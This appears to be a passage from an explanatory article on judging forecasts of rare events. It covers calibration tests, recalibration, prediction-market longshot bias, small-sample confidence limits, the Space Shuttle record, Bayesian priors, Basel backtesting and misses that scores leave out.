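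Their solution uses e-values, which are never negative and average at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. One way to build e-values is to imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets against the forecaster. Suppose the forecaster says 1% for every question and the sceptic thinks the right figure is 3%. The sceptic's money is multiplied by 3 (3%/1%) each time an event happens and by about 0.98 (97%/99%) each time it doesn't. If the forecaster is right, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 97/99 = 1.

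If the forecasts are calibrated, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the sceptic's money ever reaches $20 to at most 1 in 20, no matter how often anyone looks. An analyst can therefore reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as the money reaches $20, even if it later falls. Three events in the first ten forecasts would bring the money to about $23. After 100 forecasts, the sceptic would have $11 if four events had occurred and $35 if five had.

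In this example, the logarithm of the sceptic's money is the forecaster's total log score minus the sceptic's, so the bet is a running comparison of log scores. The sceptic may change the rival forecast but has to fix it before each outcome is known. A poorly chosen rival can miss real errors, and testing forecasts of rare events still takes many forecasts. Even if the true rate is 3%, as the sceptic believes, reaching $20 takes more than 200 forecasts on average.

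### Forecasts of size

Arnold and colleagues designed their tests for forecasts of a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, where the forecaster gives a probability for every possible range. The standard check uses the probability the forecaster gave to outcomes no larger than the one that occurred. For a calibrated forecaster, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of them fall below 0.1.

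A miscalibrated forecaster can pass this check. Gneiting and Resin describe an "unfocused" forecaster whose forecasts lean too high half the time and too low the other half. The biases cancel, so the values are spread evenly. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, warn that analysts who rely on weak definitions like this one may label miscalibrated forecasts as calibrated. The problem is smaller for yes/no questions, where many of the definitions coincide.

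A forecast of losses or deaths can also be calibrated overall but wrong about the worst cases. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, propose two checks on outcomes above a high threshold:

- Occurrence: the share of outcomes above the threshold, divided by the average probability that the forecasts gave to exceeding it, should be close to 1.
- Severity: among the outcomes above the threshold, the sizes should match what the forecasts said about losses that large.

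Suppose each of 1,000 forecasts gives a 2% chance of a loss above $10 million, and 20 losses exceed that amount. The occurrence ratio is 1. But if the forecasts also imply that only one in twenty of these large losses will exceed $100 million, and six of the 20 do, the forecaster predicted the frequency of large losses correctly but greatly underestimated their size. Conversely, an otherwise well-calibrated forecaster who doubles every probability above the $10 million threshold passes the severity check but has an occurrence ratio of one half.

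These checks are useful because, as Brehmer and Strokorb proved, no proper score can reliably separate a correct tail from a wrong one. Allen and colleagues show that using several scores together does not solve the problem. But they define tail calibration by what happens as the threshold rises towards the largest possible outcome, where no record has any data. An analyst can check only thresholds that some outcomes have exceeded, and a good result at $10 million is weak evidence about losses of $1 billion.

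### Passing a check is not proof of calibration

Suppose four forecasters answer the same 100 questions. The first gives every question a probability of 0.5%, the second 1%, the third 2% and the fourth 3%. One of the 100 events happens. All four forecasters pass the check with 90% consistency bars, though their probabilities differ by up to a factor of six and at most one of them can be right. Passing therefore means only that the check detected no miscalibration. Estimating how far the true rate could be from the stated one requires confidence limits.

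This distinction was central to a dispute about AI forecasts. In 2023, Metaculus reviewed its 64 resolved yes/no questions on AI after a critic called the results "near chance". Its community prediction, a median of users' forecasts, had a Brier score of 0.207. A second forecast, which gave more weight to users with good records and pushed the result towards 0% or 100%, scored 0.182. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

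Metaculus then simulated the outcomes on the assumption that the community's average forecast on each question was exactly right. Nearly a quarter of the simulated scores were worse than the real score of 0.207, so the real score was not a sign of miscalibration. The staff claimed only that they lacked the data to show that the forecasts were miscalibrated.

That conclusion is sound, but the comparison with 50% is a weak test of skill. If fewer than about 29% of the questions resolved as yes, someone who knew only the base rate could have scored better than 0.207 by forecasting that rate every time.

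The figure also depends on which forecasts are counted. The critic's score of 0.237 came from a subset of the AI questions. According to a comment on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, Metaculus's score on all subjects in March 2023 was 0.092 for the forecasts standing at resolution, but 0.126 for forecasts over the whole time the questions were open.

The 2023 figures don't cover questions resolved since then. Bright Line Watch wrote in 2026 that the community prediction "consistently performs extremely well" in the site's tournaments, but a high rank shows only that it beat other forecasters, who may have been miscalibrated.

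### Correcting for past bias

Dividing forecaster B's probabilities by three would be a simple form of recalibration, which means adjusting new forecasts to remove a pattern in past errors. A common method fits a straight line on the log-odds scale:

ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)] = *a* + *b* ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the stated probability and *q* is the corrected one. The analyst picks the *a* and *b* that best fit past outcomes. A negative *a* lowers every probability, and a *b* above 1 moves probabilities away from 50%. This method, also known as Platt scaling, is popular among builders of AI forecasting systems. *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say* cites one case in which it improved the Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934.

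Bright Line Watch uses a more flexible curve. In July 2026 it asked 568 political scientists for the probability of each of six threats to US democracy, such as the president suspending habeas corpus, the right to challenge a detention in court. In its earlier surveys, experts had expected more bad events than happened. To correct for this, it fitted a smooth curve (a binomial generalized additive model) to the median expert forecasts and outcomes for past questions, estimating how often events happened at each level of the median. It then used the curve to convert the new medians into corrected probabilities.

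After the correction, the experts' forecast was a 14% chance that two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or the Senate would refuse to concede in 2026. The Metaculus community gave 17%, and three AI forecasting systems gave between 26% and 42%.

The correction assumes that today's experts are as pessimistic as past ones were, on similar questions and in a similar political climate. If the experts have heard about their bias and already lowered their forecasts, the correction lowers them a second time. If threats to democracy have become more common, forecasts that used to be too pessimistic may now be right, and the correction would make them worse. A curve fitted to one period's outcomes can't show whether the experts exaggerated the risk or the period was lucky.

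Correcting forecasts using past results is least reliable for rare events. Suppose experts gave a 2% probability to each of 100 past events. If two happened, no correction is needed. If one happened, 2% would be corrected to 1%, and if none happened, to 0%. Fitting a smooth curve reduces these jumps by also using forecasts at higher probabilities, but it relies on the experts' bias being similar at 2% and at 20%.

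Bright Line Watch also asked how likely each threat was to succeed if someone attempted it. It had no past forecasts of this kind to use for a correction, so it reported the answers uncorrected and warned that they were probably too pessimistic as well. The experts gave a 27% chance that, if a losing candidate refused to concede, either that candidate or nobody would be sworn in by the end of January 2027. Multiplying this by the corrected 14% gives an overall risk of about 4%, but the 27% has not been corrected for bias.

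Sometimes recalibration should not correct for past errors. Metaculus forecasters gave a 7% chance that a senior US military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post in 2025–2026. A recently retired vice admiral had already met the criteria by filing to run for Congress in January 2026, but the question stayed open until two AI systems pointed this out. A correction fitted to such cases would raise other forecasts of 7%, even though the forecasters had missed a piece of news and may have judged the risk well.

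### Longshots in prediction markets

Low prices on prediction markets usually overstate the probability of an event. On Kalshi, a US exchange, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so people often read a price of 5 cents as a probability of 5%. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025), in *Makers and Takers*, studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025, using prices from the last ten days before each market closed. Buyers who paid less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. If 5-cent contracts lose 60% on average, they pay out about 2% of the time.

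This pattern, in which bets on unlikely outcomes cost too much and bets on likely ones too little, is called the favourite–longshot bias. Bürgi and colleagues found it across a wide range of subjects, and found some evidence that it is shrinking.

Fees explain only a little of the bias. Under Kalshi's formula, the fee on a 5-cent contract is about a third of a cent, or 7% of the price. Page and Clemen (2013) suggest that traders dislike tying up money without interest, and a bet on the favourite ties up more of it. That may matter for contracts with months to run, but hardly for the last ten days. Bürgi and colleagues point instead to traders' optimism about their own bets. They found the bias both among traders who made offers and among those who accepted them, but it was stronger among those who accepted. The bias is not inevitable, since earlier research found none on the Iowa Electronic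 Markets, a university project that charged no fees.

In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) fitted the log-odds line above to 58.7 million Kalshi trades and showed that the size and even the direction of the error depend on the subject and the time left. A slope *b* above 1 indicates a longshot bias, and one below 1 indicates the opposite. The last column of the table uses Le's slopes to convert a 10-cent price into a probability, assuming *a* is zero.

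| Subject | Time before the market closed | Slope | Probability implied by a 10-cent price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1 week to 1 month | 1.83 | 1.8% |
| Sports | 12 to 24 hours | 1.05 | 9.1% |
| Weather | Under 1 hour | 0.69 | 18% |

The average slope across all subjects was 0.99 in the last hour and 1.32 more than a month ahead. Similarly, *Event contract data used as probability gauge, Kalshi study finds* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes a study of 2.24 million resolved Kalshi markets in which prices behaved more like probabilities as events approached. The large number of trades makes such results look more certain than they are. Le's political data include 4.9 million trades but only 6,609 contracts, and a single election can settle many contracts at once.

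The evidence is thinnest for the lowest prices. Le's main analysis excludes prices below 5 cents, though the results held when Le extended it down to 2 cents. The loss of over 60% that Bürgi and colleagues report covers all prices under 10 cents. Extending Le's line for politics down to 1 cent would give a probability of 0.02%, about 45 times lower than the price implies, but the main analysis doesn't show that the line stays straight that far down. Kalshi's prices also move in whole cents and stop at 1 cent, so a trader who thinks an event has a 0.1% chance can't express that in the price.

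## What a small sample can show

A forecaster who gives a 2% chance to each of 100 independent events expects two of them to happen. Even if every forecast is exactly right, there is a 13% chance that none will (0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.133). If none do, a critic could take that as proof that the forecaster exaggerated the risk, and a supporter could call it luck. The record can't settle that argument, but simple arithmetic shows that it does rule out some rates.

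### No events and the rule of three

Suppose that none of *n* independent events happened and that each had the same true probability *p*. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls as *p* rises. A common convention is to reject any *p* for which that chance is below 5%. The highest rate that survives satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no events in 100 trials, rates up to about 3% are compatible with the record at the 95% level.

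The rule of three is a good approximation unless *n* is very small. The exact limit is 2.95% for 100 trials (the rule gives 3%), 9.5% for 30 (the rule gives 10%) and 26% for 10 (the rule gives 30%). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule for more than 30 patients. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom claimed their operations had no deaths or complications.

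The rule also gives the number of event-free questions needed to support a low forecast. An upper limit of 1% requires 300 questions, and a limit of 0.1% requires 3,000.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a medical example. Radiologists inject patients with a contrast agent to make scans clearer, and the standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 0.15% of them. A new agent causes none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three puts the upper limit on its reaction rate at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of no reactions in 167 patients. Showing that the new agent is safer would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

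The limit, 3/*n*, is the true rate at which a record of *n* cases with no events would occur about 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/*n*, because that probability also depends on what the reader believed before seeing the record.

### Exact binomial limits

When some events have happened, the record also rules out rates that are too low. The exact binomial limits, or Clopper–Pearson limits, apply the same reasoning at both ends. The upper limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of events or fewer, and the lower limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or more.

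| Events | Questions | Observed rate | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 0.03% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 100 | 2% | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 100 | 5% | 1.6% | 11.3% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The upper limit in the first row is 3.6% instead of 3% because the two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three allows 5% at the upper end. Anyone publishing a limit should state whether it is one-sided or two-sided.

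With one event in 100 questions, the upper limit of the range for the true rate is over 200 times the lower one. The range narrows mainly as the number of events grows, so a record of 1,000 questions with a single event leaves a range almost as wide in relative terms. It takes about ten events to estimate the rate to within a factor of roughly two in either direction.

### Comparing two forecasters

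A reader often needs to know only which of two forecasters to trust, not the true rate. The likelihood ratio compares the two by dividing the probability of the whole record under one forecaster's numbers by its probability under the other's. For independent questions, it is the product of the ratios for the individual outcomes. The sceptic's bet in the discussion of repeated checks was a running likelihood ratio.

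Suppose one forecaster gives every event a 1% chance and a second gives every event 0.1%. Each event that happens multiplies the likelihood ratio by 10 (1%/0.1%) in favour of the first forecaster, and each one that doesn't multiplies it by 0.991 (99%/99.9%), slightly favouring the second. In natural logarithms, which add across questions, these changes are +2.303 and −0.00905.

If the true rate is 1%, the average gain per question for the first forecaster is

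0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905 = 0.01407

Evidence of 20 to 1 requires a total of ln 20, or 2.996. Dividing 2.996 by 0.01407 gives about 213 questions. If the true rate is 0.1%, the average gain for the rival is

0.999 × 0.00905 − 0.001 × 2.303 = 0.00674

and the same division gives about 445 questions. The table repeats the calculation for other pairs of forecasts.

| Rival forecasts | Questions needed if the higher is right | Questions needed if the lower is right |
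|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 67 | 82 |
| 2% and 1% | 765 | 960 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 213 | 445 |
| 0.1% and 0.01% | 2,135 | 4,470 |

Finding out whether 2% or 1% is the better forecast takes over ten times as many questions as finding out whether 20% or 10% is, although the forecasts differ by a factor of two in both cases. When both forecasts are small, dividing them by ten multiplies the number of questions needed by about ten.

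The evidence reaches 20 to 1 on average at these numbers of questions, but single records vary a great deal. If the true rate is 1%, the ratio after 213 questions is 20 or more only if at least three events have happened, which has a 36% chance. There is a 12% chance of no events, in which case the evidence favours the wrong forecaster by about 7 to 1. A 90% chance of reaching 20 to 1 for the right forecaster requires about 800 questions.

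Evidence for the 1% forecast can also accumulate faster than evidence for the 0.1% forecast. Two events within the first 179 questions favor the 1% forecast by 20 to 1. The 0.1% forecast needs at least 332 questions without an event to get the same support, and a single event along the way raises the number of event-free questions needed by 254.

A likelihood ratio shows which of two forecasts fits the record better, but both may be bad. If events happen 5% of the time, the record will soon overwhelmingly favour a forecast of 1% over one of 0.1%, even though 1% is five times too low. The better-fitting forecast is therefore also worth checking against the exact limits.

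### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at management's rate NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

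*Challenger* was lost on the 25th Shuttle flight. The 24 earlier successes favoured management's figure over the engineers' by a ratio of only 1.3 to 1. By the exact version of the rule of three, they were also compatible with a risk as high as 12% per flight. The accident then shifted the ratio by a factor of 1,000 towards the engineers' figure.

NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003 and retired the fleet in 2011 after 135 flights. The table compares the two estimates with the full record.

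| | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses in 135 flights | 1.35 | 0.00135 |
| Chance of exactly two losses | 24% | About 1 in 1.1 million |
| Chance of two or more losses | 39% | About 1 in 1.1 million |

The likelihood ratio is about 263,000 to 1 in favour of the engineers' estimate. If all 135 flights had succeeded, the ratio would have favoured management's estimate by only 4 to 1, and reaching 20 to 1 would have taken 299 flights without a failure. Two failures can therefore be much stronger evidence against a claim of extreme safety than decades of successful flights are for it.

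Two losses in 135 Shuttle flights are consistent with a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, but also with 1 in 50 or 1 in 200, so the record doesn't prove that 1 in 100 was right. The exact 95% confidence limits run from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. These limits are based on a constant risk, although NASA changed the Shuttle after each accident.

Feynman thought NASA had better evidence than its count of losses. He argued that if the risk was not tiny, flights should have problems and near failures well before a disaster, and they did. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. In one case the erosion went a third of the way through the ring's radius. Officials described this as a safety factor of three, because a ring in a test had failed only when cut three times as deep. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so any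 erosion was a warning.

Near failures make a small sample more informative because they are more common than disasters. But to estimate the probability of a disaster from them, forecasters need to know how often a near failure leads to one. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA did not understand the O-ring erosion on earlier shuttle flights well enough to estimate how often it would lead to disaster.

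### How much the prior decides

A Bayesian analysis combines the record with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone believed about the rate beforehand. For counts of rare events, the simplest version uses a Poisson distribution for the count and a gamma distribution for the prior. If the rate per trial is λ, the Poisson probability of *k* events in *n* trials is proportional to λᵏe^(−*n*λ). A gamma prior with parameters *a* and *b* is proportional to λ^(*a* − 1)e^(−*b*λ). Multiplying the two gives

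λ^(*a* + *k* − 1)e^(−(*b* + *n*)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with *a* + *k* in place of *a* and *b* + *n* in place of *b*. The mean of a gamma distribution is *a*/*b*, so the estimate moves from *a*/*b* to (*a* + *k*)/(*b* + *n*). In effect, the prior adds *a* imaginary events in *b* imaginary trials to the real record.

The next table applies this to the Shuttle's two losses in 135 flights. The priors are invented, but their means match the two estimates Feynman reported.

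| Prior | Estimate before | Calculation | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers: *a* = 1, *b* = 100 | 1 in 100 | 3/235 | 1 in 78 |
| Management: *a* = 1, *b* = 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3/100,135 | 1 in 33,000 |

After the same two disasters, the estimates differ by a factor of more than 400. Management's estimate only triples, because 100,000 imaginary flights outweigh 135 real ones. Someone who started from the same 1 in 100,000 but held it less firmly, with *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 1,000, would get 2.01/1,135, or about 1 in 565. A prior therefore has to represent both a belief and how firmly someone held it.

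Updating a prior can obscure how badly it predicted the data. The probability of exactly two losses was 14% under the engineers' prior and about 1 in 550,000 under management's strong prior, a likelihood ratio of about 77,000 to 1 in favour of the engineers' prior. Someone who had favoured management's prior by 1,000 to 1 should now favour the engineers' by about 77 to 1.

A prior can come from the base rate of similar cases. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer whose study Feynman used, found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for mature rockets, since the total included early design errors, and he allowed that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. Entering all 2,900 flights as Shuttle flights would give them far too much weight. A smaller *b* keeps the base rate but gives the Shuttle's own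 record more weight.

The prior matters most when nothing has happened. With *k* = 0 the estimate is *a*/(*b* + *n*), so when *n* is much larger than *b*, doubling *a* doubles the estimate. Analysts who use a "noninformative" prior to avoid choosing one still have to choose among several in common use, which Winkler and colleagues show give different estimates. For the contrast agent, after 167 patients without a reaction, a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, gives an estimate of 0.6%, and the Jeffreys prior, also a standard choice, gives 0.3%. Both are above the old agent's 0.15% because both priors put half their weight on reaction rates above 50%, which no radiologist would consider plausible.

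Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior centred on the old agent's rate, with a 95% chance that the new agent's rate is less than five times as high. This prior is equivalent to data showing 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. Combined with the trial results, it gives an estimate of 0.022%, nearly 30 times lower than the estimate from a uniform prior. But one-seventh of the old agent's rate is a strong conclusion to draw from 167 patients, and it comes mostly from the shape of the prior. Anyone reporting such an estimate should show the results for several priors.

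Skipping the prior and using the rule of three's upper limit as a cautious estimate can backfire by making a danger look less likely. When Smith's newborn daughter Casey was screened for a rare metabolic disorder, hers was the first positive result after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.023% for the false-positive rate. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000, so using that limit as the estimate gives Casey about a 2% chance of having it. A Bayesian estimate of the false-positive rate, 1 in 14,000, gives 5.3%.

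Adding upper limits together also gives too high a limit for the total risk. Suppose a system fails if either of two parts fails, and each part has passed 100 tests. The rule of three gives each part an upper limit of 3%, and adding these gives 6%. But if both parts really failed 3% of the time, the chance of 200 clean tests would be about 0.2%, far below the 5% that the rule is meant to allow. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule of three because its pessimism compounds in this way.

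### Events that share a cause

All the calculations so far assume that outcomes are independent. When a bank fails, other banks that lent to it may fail too, and a flaw in one widely used AI model can cause incidents at many companies. A record of such events contains less information than a record of the same number of independent events.

Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 1,000 events and ten happen. If the events are independent, the exact 95% confidence limits on the true rate are 0.5% and 1.8%. If instead the events form 100 independent clusters of ten, and the events in each cluster either all happen or all don't, the ten that happened are a single cluster. The record then amounts to one event in 100 trials, and the limits widen to 0.03% and 5.4%. If no events had happened, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3% with clustering, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 events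 were independent.

Most clusters are less extreme. Survey statisticians measure the loss with an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would estimate the rate equally well:

effective sample size = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Here *n* is the number of questions, *m* is the number in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between two outcomes in the same cluster. The results for 1,000 questions in clusters of ten are as follows.

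| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 526 |
| 0.5 | 182 |
| 1 | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between events in a cluster cuts the effective sample size nearly in half. If each event has a 1% chance, then at that correlation, once one happens, the chance of each of the others in its cluster rises to about 11%. A record with few events can't show whether the correlation is 0 or 0.1, so the analyst usually has to judge it from how the events come about.

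Several forecasts of one event are an extreme case of dependent forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance every day for 30 days, a rival gives it 0.1%, and then it happens. Treating the daily forecasts as independent would mean multiplying 30 ratios of 10, for evidence of 10³⁰ to 1 in favor of the first forecaster. The evidence is actually 10 to 1, because there was only one event. It is the same error to treat a forecaster's answers to 20 questions as independent when a single election will settle them all.

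The two Shuttle losses may not have been fully independent. *Challenger* was lost to failed O-rings, and *Columbia* to foam that broke off its fuel tank and damaged a wing. But a passage quoted in *Feynman’s Challenger appendix* describes the same organizational failure behind both, in which engineers recognized the danger and managers dismissed it. Even if the losses are counted as one event, one loss in 135 flights would still favour the engineers' estimate over management's by about 260 to 1.

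### The Basel traffic-light test

Bank supervisors judge forecasts of rare trading losses by a rule whose error rates are set in advance. Each day, a bank uses a risk model to estimate its value at risk, the loss that its trading should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. Over a year of about 250 trading days, a correct model produces 2.5 exceptions on average.

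The Basel Committee is an international group of bank supervisors. Its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorts models by their number of exceptions into a green zone (zero to four), a yellow zone (five to nine), and a red zone (ten or more). The table gives the chance of landing in each zone, assuming independent days, using figures from the Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

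| True rate of exceptions | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time, and a model that produces exceptions twice as often as it should stays in it 44% of the time. The Committee rejected a single pass mark because any mark would either fail too many correct models or pass too many inaccurate ones. For example, failing models at seven exceptions would reject only 1.4% of correct models but pass 37.5% of models with a true exception rate of 3%. Passing such a model matters because, if trading results follow a normal distribution, a correct model's risk figure is nearly 25% higher.

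In 1996 the green zone left a bank's capital requirement alone, and the red zone normally raised its multiplier from 3 to 4. In the yellow zone the supervisor would normally add between 0.40 and 0.85 to the multiplier unless the bank could show that its model was sound. Likelihood ratios support this gradual approach. Five exceptions favour a model with a true rate of 2% over a correct model by less than 3 to 1, while eight favour it by 22 to 1. Barclays had five exceptions in 2025, which kept it in the yellow zone, according to a report listed in Risk.net's *Nine US banks could be caught by Fed’s revised market risk rule*. That count alone is weak evidence against its model.

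The test detects only understated risk. A model that greatly overstates the bank's risk will have no exceptions and stay in the green zone, even though it is badly calibrated.

Dependence between exceptions also changes the error rates. Suppose a model has the correct 1% rate overall, but its exceptions always come on pairs of consecutive days. Its chance of leaving the green zone rises only from 11% to 13%, but its chance of landing in the red zone rises from 0.03% to 0.9%. Market turmoil produces such clusters. A report listed in Risk.net's *Fourteen US banks poised to benefit from curtailed market risk rule* describes a volatile quarter in which US banks' exceptions more than doubled. The Committee recognized in 1996 that ten exceptions caused by one sudden market shift might not deserve the same response as ten separate incidents. It allowed supervisors to depart from the usual response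 only in the most extraordinary circumstances, which kept banks from excusing every bad year.

The Basel Committee now lists the 1996 document as superseded. Its successor, *Internal models approach* (2022 version), keeps the same zone boundaries but renames the yellow zone amber. It sets the multiplier at 1.5 in the green zone, 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone and 2 in the red zone. It also requires tests of individual trading desks, which lose the right to use their own models after more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 1% level or more than 30 at the 2.5% level. A day with a missing trading result or risk figure counts as an exception, so missing data can't improve a bank's record.

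Not every jurisdiction has adopted the wider package of trading rules that includes this version. US agencies proposed a revised market-risk rule in March 2026, according to the law firm Debevoise (2026). The European Commission plans to delay its version until the end of 2029, unless EU governments or the European Parliament veto the delay, according to the Reuters article *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*.

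The Committee's method also works for other sample sizes. The yellow zone starts at the first count for which a correct model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many exceptions or fewer, and the red zone starts where that chance reaches 99.99%. For 100 independent forecasts of 1%, yellow would start at three events and red at six. If the events happened 3% of the time, the forecaster would have a 42% chance of staying in the green zone, compared with 13% for a bank model whose exceptions were just as frequent but which was tested over 250 days.

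## Misses that never enter the score

In most forecasting records, a question that the forecaster skips or the website annuls drops out of the average, regardless of what happened. The Basel rules, by contrast, count a day with missing data against the bank.

An unscored miss is an event that a reader would count against a forecaster but that the published score leaves out. If a forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and it happens, the miss enters the score when the question resolves as yes, but not when the site annuls the question.

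A few omissions can greatly change a record of rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 303 questions. Three resolve as yes, 297 resolve as no, and the site annuls the other three. The published record shows 3 events in 300 questions, which is perfect calibration. If the event happened in all three annulled cases, the real frequency was 6 in 303, about twice the forecast, and no check of the published scores could reveal the difference.

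### Questions that nobody asked or answered

Most events never have a question written about them. Question writers leave out some subjects because they are hard to judge. *Long list of AI questions* separates questions that would suit a forecasting tournament from those that nobody could resolve with reasonable effort, though it calls the line between them "fairly arbitrary". Events covered only by the second group can happen without changing any tournament score.

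Sometimes only some forecasters get to see a question. In July 2026 Bright Line Watch asked its expert panel only six of its questions about US democracy, while the Metaculus community could forecast the others as well (*July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales*, 2026). If an event from the other questions happens, it can count against the Metaculus community but not against the experts, who gave no forecast for it in that survey.

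Forecasters also skip questions by choice, and a simple average of their scores rewards them for it. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that if a forecaster's average Brier score is better than that from always guessing 50%, some forecasts are certain to make it worse. If the average is 0.01, every forecast between 10% and 90% will do so. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.64 if it does.

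An average Brier score of 0.01 is typical for someone who forecasts only events with a probability of about 1%. If that person notices that one of the risks has risen to 20%, they can protect their average by saying nothing, even though a warning would be most useful then.

Scoring forecasters by their average lead over the crowd gives them a different reason to skip questions. If the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows the event is impossible, forecasting 0% gains only 0.0025 on the crowd. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to lead by more than 0.05 on average, so even this perfect forecast would lower their average.

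### Annulled questions and vague claims

Metaculus calls a question ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annulled when the facts are clear but the question does not fit them. It does not score forecasts on either kind. One question asked whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. The question's author didn't know that Facebook had already added one before the question opened, and the question resolved as ambiguous. Anyone who gave a low probability because they thought no such feature existed was mistaken, but the mistake did not affect their score.

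Annulment can also favour one outcome. For the question "Will anyone secretly copy this company's files by December?", a leak could prove a yes but nothing could prove a no, so the only realistic outcomes are yes and annulled. If the site scored the question only when the answer was yes, the best forecast would be 100% whatever the forecaster believed. Metaculus warns of this bad incentive if such a question is not annulled. Annulling it is fair to forecasters, but a real theft may then not affect their scores.

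Many public predictions are too vague to turn into forecasting questions. In *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger tries to grade them anyway by supplying the missing criteria. As of August 2026, it had settled 5 of the 12 claims it tracks and counted one as a hit. One of the four misses was AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years.

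The ledger lists the claim as wrong because the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. But Hinton's claim was about how well the software would perform, not how many radiologists would have jobs. Someone who compared error rates in reading scans might reach a different verdict. Hinton also gave no probability, so neither verdict could be used in a Brier score.

### An AI restriction that did not count

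An event can also nearly meet a question's criteria but fail on a detail. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The panel included AI experts and superforecasters, people chosen for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

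On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models made by the AI company Anthropic. The question was about restrictions on a release, and Anthropic had already released both models, so the suspension did not count and the question stayed open.

Many readers would see the directive as the kind of event the question was about. If it had counted, it would have been a surprise, because a 25% chance by 2028 implies, at a steady rate, a chance of well under 1% in any given week. Since it didn't count, it won't affect the panel's eventual score.

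There is still a good case for applying the criteria strictly. Metaculus compares a question's criteria to a legal contract that forecasters accept when they take part. If the organizers loosened the criteria after an event, they would be scoring people on a question nobody had answered. Loosening them here would also have penalized some of the better reasoning. Panelists who expected a restriction to come late had argued that governments usually regulate how companies deploy and use AI, not whether they can publish it. The June directive fits that argument, but resolving the question as yes would have counted against these panelists.

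The organizers can keep the criteria strict and still record near misses by attaching a dated note to the question, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in its write-up, and listing such cases next to the score. The list should also include events that meet the criteria on a technicality, although few readers would have counted them. A second question, on restricting access to a model after its release, would have taken little work to add if someone had thought of it in time.

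### Forecasts made outside the record

In August 2015 Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. By late January 2016, just before voting began, he had raised it only to 12% or 13%, according to Hot Air's *Nate Silver ponders how he got Trump so wrong* (2016). Trump won the nomination. The same article praised FiveThirtyEight's "remarkable record of success" in predicting that year's primary races.

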